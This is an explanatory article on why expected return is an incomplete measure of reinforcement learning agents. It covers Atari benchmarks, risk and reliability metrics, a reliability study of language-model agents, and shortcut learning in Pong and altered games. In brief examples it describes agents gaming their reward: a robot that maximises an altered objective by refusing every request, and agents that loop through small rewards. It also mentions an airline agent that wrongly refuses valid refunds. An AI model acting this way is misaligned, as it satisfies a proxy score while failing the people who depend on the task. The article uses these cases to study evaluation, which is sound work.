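# Why average expected return is not enough to judge what a reinforcement learning agent can do

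## What is expected return, and how did it become the standard score?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its best-known programs play Go and Atari video games, and researchers have also used it to steer balloons through the stratosphere. Researchers usually judge such a program by its *expected return*, the total reward it collects on average. People disagree about how well this average measures what a program can do, especially if the program should keep learning for as long as it runs.

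The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. In a household robot that fetches objects on request, for example, the agent receives information about its situation at each time step (camera images, the position of its arm), chooses an action (roll forward, close the gripper) and receives a *reward*, a single number. The designers might set the reward at −1 for every step, to encourage speed, and add a bonus of 10 on the step when the robot hands over the right object. The agent chooses actions from what it has observed using a rule called its *policy*, and it learns by changing that rule. One attempt, from request to handover, is an *episode*, after which the environment resets for the next attempt.

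A *task* is one fixed version of the whole problem. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines it by its possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and the typical starting states, none of which may change over time. For example, fetching cups in one flat is a task. If the owner rearranges the kitchen or starts rewarding quietness instead of speed, the robot faces a different task.

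### Return, expected return and average reward

Write $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at time $t$. The discounted return from time $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$, the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The factor lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less, and the sum stays finite even if the interaction never ends. If every episode ends, $\gamma$ can equal 1, and the return is the plain sum of the rewards. A robot that delivers a cup on its fourth step collects −1, −1, −1 and +9, for an undiscounted return of 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is about 3.85.

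Returns vary from one episode to the next, because the environment involves chance and the policy may too. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is the mean over all that chance:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0]$$

Suppose the cup is on the counter in 80% of episodes and in a cupboard in the other 20%. The robot needs four steps and earns a return of 6 when the cup is on the counter, and needs eight steps and earns a return of 2 when it is in the cupboard. The robot's undiscounted expected return is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

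Some agents have no episodes. If a new request arrives the moment the robot hands over a cup, and nobody ever resets the flat, the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual alternative to discounting is the average reward per time step:

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=1}^{h} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t]$$

The robot spends 4.8 steps on a typical request and earns 5.2 from it, so its average reward is 5.2 / 4.8, or about 1.08 per step. We can treat this number as a property of the policy alone only if the starting point and anything the robot does early on stop mattering in the long run. This condition fails if the robot can fall down the stairs and never get up again.

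Under that assumption, the two ways of handling an endless run are closely related. If we compute the discounted return from every time step and average the results, each reward is counted once at full weight, in the return that starts just before it, once at weight $\gamma$, in the return that starts a step earlier, once at $\gamma^2$, and so on. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the average of the discounted returns is $r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is ten times the average reward. The multiplier is the same for every policy, so the discount factor does not affect which policy ranks highest.

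### How researchers estimate the score

Nobody can calculate these expectations exactly for a real robot or a video game, so researchers sample. For a single policy they switch learning off, run $n$ test episodes and take the mean:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} G^{(i)}$$

Episodes make expected return easy to estimate. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that each reset allows another independent sample of a fixed policy's return. Average reward is usually estimated from one long run by dividing the total reward by the number of steps.

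Training brings in chance of its own. The agent's initial settings and its exploratory moves depend on a random *seed*, and the same algorithm with another seed can produce a different policy. To score the algorithm, and not one product of it, researchers train $m$ agents from different seeds and average a second time:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{alg}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} G^{(j,i)}$$

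Someone buying one robot wants to know $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for that robot. Someone choosing between algorithms wants $\hat{J}_{\text{alg}}$, and published tables mostly give the latter.

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) already used this procedure in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which presented software that turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement learning tasks. They gave each agent 5,000 training episodes and then 500 test episodes without learning, and repeated the trial 30 times per game. One figure in their tables therefore summarizes 15,000 test episodes played by 30 separately trained agents. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) uses a more recent variant. It trains agents for 200 rounds of a million frames each, tests the frozen network after every round, and reports the mean score over the last ten rounds and five seeds.

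An agent's expected return also depends on when it is measured. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that researchers were comparing results on the same games that had been obtained under different protocols. Some tested the final policy, while others tested at intervals during training and reported the best policy. In the game Centipede, a linear method reached a high score early in training and then lost it, while the neural network method DQN peaked much lower but held its level better. Reporting only the best policy would hide the linear method's decline. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the mean score of the most recent episodes, played while the agent is still learning. In their own benchmark, they averaged the last 100 episodes at four points between 10 and 200 million frames.

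### From a textbook to Atari

Khetarpal and colleagues trace the tradition of judging agents by average accumulated reward to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998). The tradition rests on the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Anyone who accepts this will see expected return as the goal itself and will want a good reason to use other measures alongside it.

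The Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers a common set of games for scoring agents this way. The reward was the change in the game's own score, which the researchers had not designed and could not bias towards their methods. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games and tested them on 50 others, drawn largely at random from a list on Wikipedia. A good score is about 30 in one game and tens of thousands in another, so they normalised each score by subtracting the bottom of a reference range for that game and dividing by the range's width. They considered several ranges and had reservations about using human scores for one end, because people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge of the world that no agent starts with.

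The human range still became the standard. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of the games. DeepMind reported the results on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains.

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

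In Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and the professional averaged 30.5. An agent that averages 100 points gets (100 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 341%. In Private Eye, where the professional averaged 69,571.3, the same average gives roughly 0.1%.

A decade later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still describes this as a standard metric, on which 1.0 indicates human-level performance and a higher score suggests superhuman ability. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the reference scores from the 2015 work as fixed constants for all 26 games of a common benchmark.

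In the submarine game Seaquest, whether an agent reaches "human level" depends heavily on which human it is compared with. In 2012 the best learning agent averaged 665 points, random play averaged 108, and a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600 averaged 156. If random play counts as 0% and the beginner as 100%, the agent scores about 1,160%. On the 2015 references, where random play scored 68.4 and a professional scored 42,054.7, the same 665 points come to 1.4%. The comparison is rough because the test conditions were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The percentage is a sound common unit for comparing algorithms, but a much weaker basis for saying that a program plays as well as a person.

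Expected return remained the standard score partly because it is a single number, any two algorithms can be compared on it, and it is close to what the algorithms are built to increase. Bowling and Elelimy add a less obvious reason. They count expected return among four foundations of traditional reinforcement learning, along with a mathematical model of environments as fixed and revisitable, the aim of producing a finished policy, and benchmarks made of episodes. A benchmark made of episodes has a best policy to find, a finished policy lends itself to a test phase, and a test phase with resets makes expected return easy to measure, so it is hard to replace one of the four while the other three remain in place. Michael Bowling has worked in this tradition himself. He co-wrote the 2012 Atari paper, and he and Elelimy list his poker program, DeepStack, among the celebrated results that rest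 on all four foundations.

### Objective, ranking and evidence

Researchers use return in three ways. It is the objective that a training algorithm is designed to increase, the score by which they rank agents, and evidence of what an agent can do. Arguments about return go wrong when people confuse these uses.

The training objective and the ranking score differ more than the usual justification suggests. Machado and colleagues note that researchers score Atari agents on the undiscounted sum of rewards but generally train them on discounted reward, because this tends to produce higher undiscounted scores. Many agents also train on altered rewards. DQN kept only the sign of each reward, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same tuning parameters could work for games with very different scales. For the fetching robot, this would change the return of the four-step delivery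 from 6 to −1 −1 −1 +1 = −2. If refusing a request immediately gave a return of zero, the robot would maximise the altered objective by refusing every time. The algorithm therefore maximises a stand-in for the score, usually a good one, chosen because it makes learning easier.

Return has few serious rivals as a score for ranking agents. Even Bowling and Elelimy, who want to judge continually learning agents differently, concede that leaderboards may still have to use expected discounted return. They object that estimating it requires an environment that can be reset to its starting state, or one where the agent can undo anything it has done. The real world allows neither; for example, a person cannot unread a sentence.

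The dispute is mainly about whether a high score is evidence of ability. The 2012 Atari results were an early warning that it may not be. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the policy that outscored every learning agent took no action at all, and so never lost a point. The ranking is correct, since doing nothing did earn the most, but it is no evidence that the policy can play tennis. Machado and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent collects points by circling through a loop of small rewards and ignores what a human player would take to be the aim of the game. They write that score is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", though they still use it because everyone else does.

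### The complaint from continual learning

In both of those cases, the reward fits the game badly. The criticism in the review by Khetarpal and colleagues applies even when the reward is exactly right, and it uses three more terms.

A *skill* is a learned way of bringing about a particular result, and it may be useful in more than one task. Gripping a cup, for example, helps with both fetching it and loading a dishwasher. An *option* is the formal version of a skill. It specifies the states in which the skill may start, the policy it follows while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. The gripping skill might start when a cup is within reach, follow a policy that moves the arm and fingers, and stop when the cup is held or has slipped. A *continual learner*, or lifelong learner, is an agent meant to keep learning for as long as it operates. Khetarpal and colleagues describe it as facing an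 endless stream of tasks, often without being told where one ends and the next begins. It should pick up skills, build on them later, keep the old ones, and recover quickly when something changes. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) lists similar requirements. The agent must avoid forgetting, keep new learning from disrupting old, reuse what it knows, and learn efficiently from experience.

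Khetarpal and colleagues imagine an algorithm that solves a sequence of related tasks by discovering skills. They write that accumulated return is "a strong primary indicator" of how well the algorithm learns. But return does not show whether the skills are robust, or whether the agent uses what it learned in one task across the rest of its lifetime. They would keep return as a measure and add targeted test questions.

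This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and "no insight" overstates it. A robot whose grip fails on wet cups will lose reward in any test that includes wet cups. But return reflects only the situations the test covers, so if none of the cups is wet, the weak grip doesn't lower it. Even when the test includes wet cups, return is only a total. If the robot's expected return drops from 5.2 to 4.4, the cause may be a slippery cup, a worn wheel or a cupboard it has forgotten how to open.

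Longer and more varied testing can close the gaps in coverage, which is why some researchers hold that average reward over a long enough lifetime already captures everything that matters. But distinguishing the wet cup from the worn wheel still requires breaking the average down by situation or skill and reporting more than one number.

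## How can agents with the same average return differ in what they can do?

Agent A earns a return of 50 in every episode, while agent B earns 100 in half of its episodes and 0 in the other half, so both have an expected return of 50. Almost everyone would choose A to deliver medicine if a return of 0 meant that nothing arrived. B may be the better choice for finding new antibiotics, where one excellent result is worth more than many fair ones.

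A published score is usually an average over the episodes of one policy, over seeds and over tasks, and often over points in training. Each average discards information, but the loss matters for a different reason in each case, and researchers have proposed different remedies.

### Good and bad episodes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. If $X$ is the return and $\text{VaR}_\alpha$ is the return that marks off that worst fraction, then

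$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)]$$

To estimate CVaR, we sort the returns, keep the lowest share $\alpha$ and average them. In ten typical episodes, agent B earns 0 five times and 100 five times. The worst 20% is two episodes, so B's CVaR is 0, while A's is 50. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses CVaR for agents that defend simulated computer networks. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and 1,000 test episodes, the CVaR of a single policy is the average of only about 50 episodes, so tail measures need far more testing than means do.

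A simpler measure is the *threshold success rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent's return reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 40, A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time. Raising the threshold to 60 leaves B's success rate unchanged, but A never succeeds. Because the threshold can change which agent ranks higher, evaluators should choose it based on the application before they look at the results.

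GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose a success rate for buyers who cannot inspect the policy they are buying. An episode counts as a success only if the agent reaches its goal and also stays within a safety budget. If the buyer checked safety alone, a policy that ended every episode at once would pass. GS and colleagues also calculate how bad the true failure rate could be, given $k$ failures in $N$ independent episodes. With confidence $1-\delta$ it is at most

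$$\hat{p}_{\max} = \mathcal{B}_{1-\delta}(k+1,\, N-k)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_{1-\delta}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution. With no failures this reduces to $1 - \delta^{1/N}$. A buyer who wants 90% confidence that the policy fails at most 5% of the time needs 45 episodes without a failure, or 77 with one failure. The guarantee covers only the conditions of the test.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, give the name *policy reproducibility* to a policy's ability to earn similar returns each time it runs. They point out that infinitely many distributions of return have the same mean, and they recommend a lower confidence bound, which in its simplest form subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the mean $\mu$:

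$$\text{LCB} = \mu - \lambda\sigma$$

The user sets $\lambda$ according to how much unpredictability matters. A has a standard deviation of 0 and B of 50, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ their scores are 50 and 25. But this formula penalises returns above the average as heavily as those below it. An agent that earns 50 in half of its episodes and 150 in the rest never does worse than A, yet with $\lambda = 1.5$ it scores 25 and A scores 50. CVaR avoids this problem because the worst 20% of the new agent's episodes average 50, the same as A's.

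### Lucky and unlucky seeds

Suppose that a team trains ten agents from ten seeds, and the average return over all agents and episodes is 50. Every agent might behave like B, or five might always earn 100 while the other five always earn 0. In the second case, the team can test the agents and keep a good one, but if all ten behave like B, choosing among them won't help. A continual learner that learns in someone's home has only one run, so its owner can't discard unlucky seeds.

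Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed a set of measures that separate these cases. They measure spread and risk across episodes of a finished policy, across training runs, and over time within a run. For spread they use the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If $\bar{R}_i$ is the mean episode reward of run $i$ over some stretch of training, and there are $I$ runs, the dispersion across runs is

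$$\text{DR} = \text{IQR}\left(\{\bar{R}_i\}_{i=1}^{I}\right)$$

The interquartile range of final returns is 0 when all ten runs end at 50, and 100 when five end at 100 and five at 0. To measure risk across runs, Chan and colleagues apply CVaR to the runs' results. The two measures are best used together, because the interquartile range leaves out the extremes. If two runs in ten end at 0 and eight end at 62.5, the mean is again 50 and the interquartile range is 0, although a fifth of the training runs failed completely. The CVaR at 20%, the average of the worst two runs, is also 0, but for CVaR that is the worst possible value here.

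A low spread in returns does not mean that an agent performs well. In one of Bates and colleagues' network simulations, agents penalized only when the attacker had taken every machine had much steadier training curves than agents with detailed rewards, but they defended the network worst of all. Their curves may have been steadier partly because the interquartile range is measured in units of reward, so reward functions that produce small totals tend to produce small spreads.

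### Many tasks in one number

A task with an unusual scale can also dominate an average over tasks. Suppose an algorithm plays four Atari games with two seeds each, and its eight human-normalised scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 8.0. The mean is 1.4, well above the human level of 1.0, although seven of the eight runs scored below 1.0.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean*, which pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Here that leaves 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.5. The median is also 0.5, but it varies more when there are only a few runs because it depends on only the middle one or two values. The paper also recommends reporting the uncertainty of the result. To estimate it, researchers repeatedly draw new sets of runs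 at random from the existing ones within each task, recalculate the score for each set, and report the range that holds 95% of these scores.

The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms on a small budget, but it is a poor way to find out what an agent cannot do. Suppose a generalist succeeds half the time on each of four tasks, while a specialist always succeeds on two and never on the other two. Both have a mean success rate of 0.5. Their interquartile means are also 0.5, because dropping the specialist's best and worst tasks leaves a 1 and a 0.

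A *performance profile*, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, does separate them. It is a curve that gives, for every threshold $\tau$, the share of runs that score above it. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs per task and scores $x_{m,n}$,

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At a threshold of 0.25 the generalist's curve stands at 100% and the specialist's at 50%. At 0.75 the figures are 0% and 50%. The curve still leaves out which two tasks the specialist has mastered, and for that we need the scores task by task.

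Danijar Hafner's *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduces Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. An agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, along with small rewards and penalties for changes in health. Its return is therefore roughly the number of achievements it unlocked. An average return of about 9 could come from unlocking the same nine easy achievements in every episode or a varying selection from all 22.

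Hafner reports a success rate for every achievement, the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once, and combines the rates with a form of geometric mean. If $s_i$ is the success rate for achievement $i$ in per cent, and there are $N$ achievements,

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

With four achievements, the generalist would score 50 and the specialist $\sqrt{101} - 1$, or about 9. The logarithm gives rare successes a lot of weight. Raising one success rate from 0% to 1% adds as much to the score as raising another from 49.5% to 100%. This suits a benchmark meant to detect new abilities as they appear, since most agents never mine a diamond, even once in a hundred episodes. It would be a poor way to choose a hospital robot, because reliability matters more there than occasional success at a new task.

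Real algorithms can rank differently on mean reward and Crafter score. In Hafner's tests, Rainbow earned a higher mean reward than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but a slightly lower Crafter score (4.3% against 4.6%). Human experts had a Crafter score of 50.5%. The differences between the two algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence about how Rainbow and PPO compare.

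### Change over time

An average over an agent's lifetime leaves out the order of its scores. Suppose three agents are each measured ten times at equal intervals. The first scores 50 every time. The second scores 0 five times and then 100 five times, because it has learned the task. The third scores 100 five times and then 0 five times, because its performance has collapsed. All three average 50, but the third is the worst one to keep using.

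Chan and colleagues' dispersion across time measures jitter in the learning curve. It replaces each measurement with its change from the previous one, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. It then takes the interquartile range of these changes within a sliding window and averages the results. This works for a curve that keeps bouncing up and down, but it can miss a single collapse, because one large fall among many small changes lies outside the middle half of the values. If the window holds five changes, the collapsed agent's dispersion is 0, the same as the steady agent's.

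Chan and colleagues therefore add two measures of risk over time. Short-term risk is the CVaR of the changes from one measurement to the next. Long-term risk is the average of the largest *drawdowns*, where a drawdown is how far the agent's current score is below its best score so far. The worst 20% of drawdowns average 100 for the collapsed agent and 0 for the steady agent and the learner. If the agent faces several tasks, a drawdown may mean that it has forgotten an old task or that the current one is harder. Telling these apart requires testing the agent on each task again after each stage of learning.

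### Reliability in fifteen language-model agents

For recent AI systems, the largest set of results on these questions comes from *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching the web or changing a booking, and reads the result before choosing the next. Researchers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completes. This is its expected return when the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

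Accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent that completed a task once would complete it again. If the generalist and the specialist attempt every task twice, the generalist succeeds both times on 25% of the tasks and the specialist on 50%. The generalist succeeds at least once on 75% of the tasks and the specialist on 50%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites a finding from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, that agents that succeed 60% of the time in a single attempt may succeed only 25% of the time when they have to do so repeatedly.

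In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 that contained errors. Every model attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, which left smaller sources of variation such as rounding errors and server load.

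Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and divided them into twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
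| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, with altered data formats and with reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; mildness of the violations that occur |

Outcome consistency has a simple formula. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks,

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

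Outcome consistency gives a task a score of 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An airline agent that wrongly refuses a valid refund in two runs out of five gets 0.04 for that task. The generalist scores 0 and the specialist scores 1. Crafter's formula ranks them the other way round because it favours breadth, while outcome consistency favours an agent whose owner can learn which tasks to give it.

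When they announced their work in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Those figures came from an earlier version of the formula, which, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. The final range is 55% to 87%, but those results also include newer models and repairs to the test software.

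To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. *Calibration* compares confidence with success rates. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell from these scores which answers to check. *Discrimination* is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. The Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, combines both.

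Across both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety was reported separately so that a good average could not hide rare disasters. Newer models were generally more accurate, but their reliability rose much less, with a moderate improvement on τ-bench. On GAIA, accuracy and reliability are only loosely connected. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent with 25.7% accuracy and a reliability of 0.82, while GPT-5.5, with 62.8% accuracy according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for that model, has a reliability of 0.79.

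The τ-bench results for three models show where the gains came from. They come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
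| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

More than four-fifths of the difference in reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from predictability. Consistency rose by only 0.10 while accuracy almost quadrupled. Robustness was already near its maximum, though for other models it fell noticeably when the researchers reworded the instructions.

The predictability figure in these tables is the Brier score, which partly depends on accuracy. An agent that is always certain of success gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent scores as more predictable just by failing less often. Outcome consistency also partly depends on accuracy. It can be anything from 0 to 1 at 50% accuracy, but it cannot be lower than 0.36 at 80% or lower than 0.96 at 99%. The minimum rises in the same way as accuracy approaches zero. On GAIA, the weakest agent has 12.9% accuracy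 and an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent with 79.2% accuracy, so high consistency is a good sign only when considered together with accuracy.

This arithmetic supports the main objection to the study, that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tests harder. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think reliability would stop mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

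Whether the reliability gains are "small" depends on the scale. The least reliable agent falls 0.31 short of perfect reliability and the most reliable falls 0.13 short, a reduction of more than half. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight line through their earlier results would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. It is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but much weaker evidence about how fast reliability will improve.

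### Abilities the test episodes never exercise

All of these measures summarize results already collected. CVaR at 5% can reveal a failure that occurs in one episode in twenty, but it can't show how an agent handles wet cups if every cup in the test was dry. The results can also omit events that happened during the test. In the simulators that Bates and colleagues used, the attacker and the defending agent both act within one time step, and the agent receives its reward at the end. If the attacker already controls two machines and takes over a third, but the agent restores the third before the step ends, the reward reflects only the first two. Two agents could therefore have identical returns in every episode even if one let the attacker in far more often. To capture this difference, Bates and colleagues had to count compromised machines both during the step and at its end, and record the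 larger number.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a more complete failure in ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent must download and clean trade records from an unreliable source. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The software around the models handled the hard parts, such as retrying failed downloads and removing duplicates. On one task, two unrelated models had identical scores on every seed, so no measure of spread or risk could have distinguished them.

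Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. Statistics beyond the mean also became useful again on this test. GPT-4o ranked fifth by average score but scored 0.00 in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

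## Does a high score show that a skill is robust?

Suppose that in the flat where the fetching robot learns, every cup stands next to a blue kettle. One robot learns to recognise cups, and another learns to drive to the kettle and grip whatever stands beside it. As long as the kettle stays where it is, the two robots make the same movements and earn the same expected return of 5.2. If the owner moves the kettle, only the first robot still delivers cups.

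More testing in the same flat can't separate them. A policy's expected return in an environment $E$ is an average over the histories $h$ of observations and actions that can occur there:

$$J_E(\pi) = \sum_h P_E(h \mid \pi)\, G(h)$$

If two policies choose the same action after every history that occurs in $E$, each history has the same probability under both. Their returns then have the same distribution, and so the same mean, spread and CVaR.

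Researchers call a rule like "go to the kettle" a *shortcut*. It relies on something that accompanies the right answer during training, and it fails when the two no longer occur together.

### Pong agents that follow the wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past a computer-controlled opponent. The opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of more than 99% between the two heights. An agent can therefore position its own paddle correctly by watching the opponent and largely ignoring the ball. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

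The researchers found the shortcut because they had built agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles. To check whether the agents relied on seeing the opponent, the researchers made it invisible while it kept playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play.

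*Importance maps*, a common way of inspecting neural networks, had not revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice, and in Pong they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But they don't show how the agent uses those parts. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore pairs attention measurements with robustness tests in Breakout, repeated on ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps.

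Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained their readable agents. The new agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. The first agents could therefore have learned a policy that follows the ball, but the reward did not favor it over the one they learned.

### The same games, made easier

A failure in one game could be an isolated case, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* looked for similar failures across the Atari benchmark. It used HackAtari, a tool introduced by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024). The original game code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes a game's rules by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. To make the Pong opponent stand still, for example, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is travelling towards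 the agent, it resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

By 2025 the software offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Some change colours, some move objects by a few pixels, and many remove a danger or stop something that normally moves. The main comparison covered 17 games, 32 variations and six algorithms that learn from the screen image: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. Most of the agents came from public collections, and all six kinds had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. The researchers tested the agents on the altered games with no further training, which is called a *zero-shot test*, and every algorithm's average score fell.

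For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited about 130 non-professional players online, aged 18 to 73, with at least eight for each game. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Scores were higher on the variation than in the test for 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

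The agents did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The raw scores for seven games show how uneven the results are.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
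| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

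Freeway is perhaps the oddest case. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, so with every car stopped there is almost nothing to avoid. DQN averaged 27 crossings per game when the cars were moving, but it made none when they were stopped.

Some agents coped better. IMPALA's average over the full set of variations stayed above the professional human reference score, despite its heavy losses in the 15-game comparison. This was possible because IMPALA had started far above the reference in many games, and the average, an interquartile mean, leaves out the worst results. IMPALA also had a more complex network than the other agents, so its training method may not fully explain its better performance.

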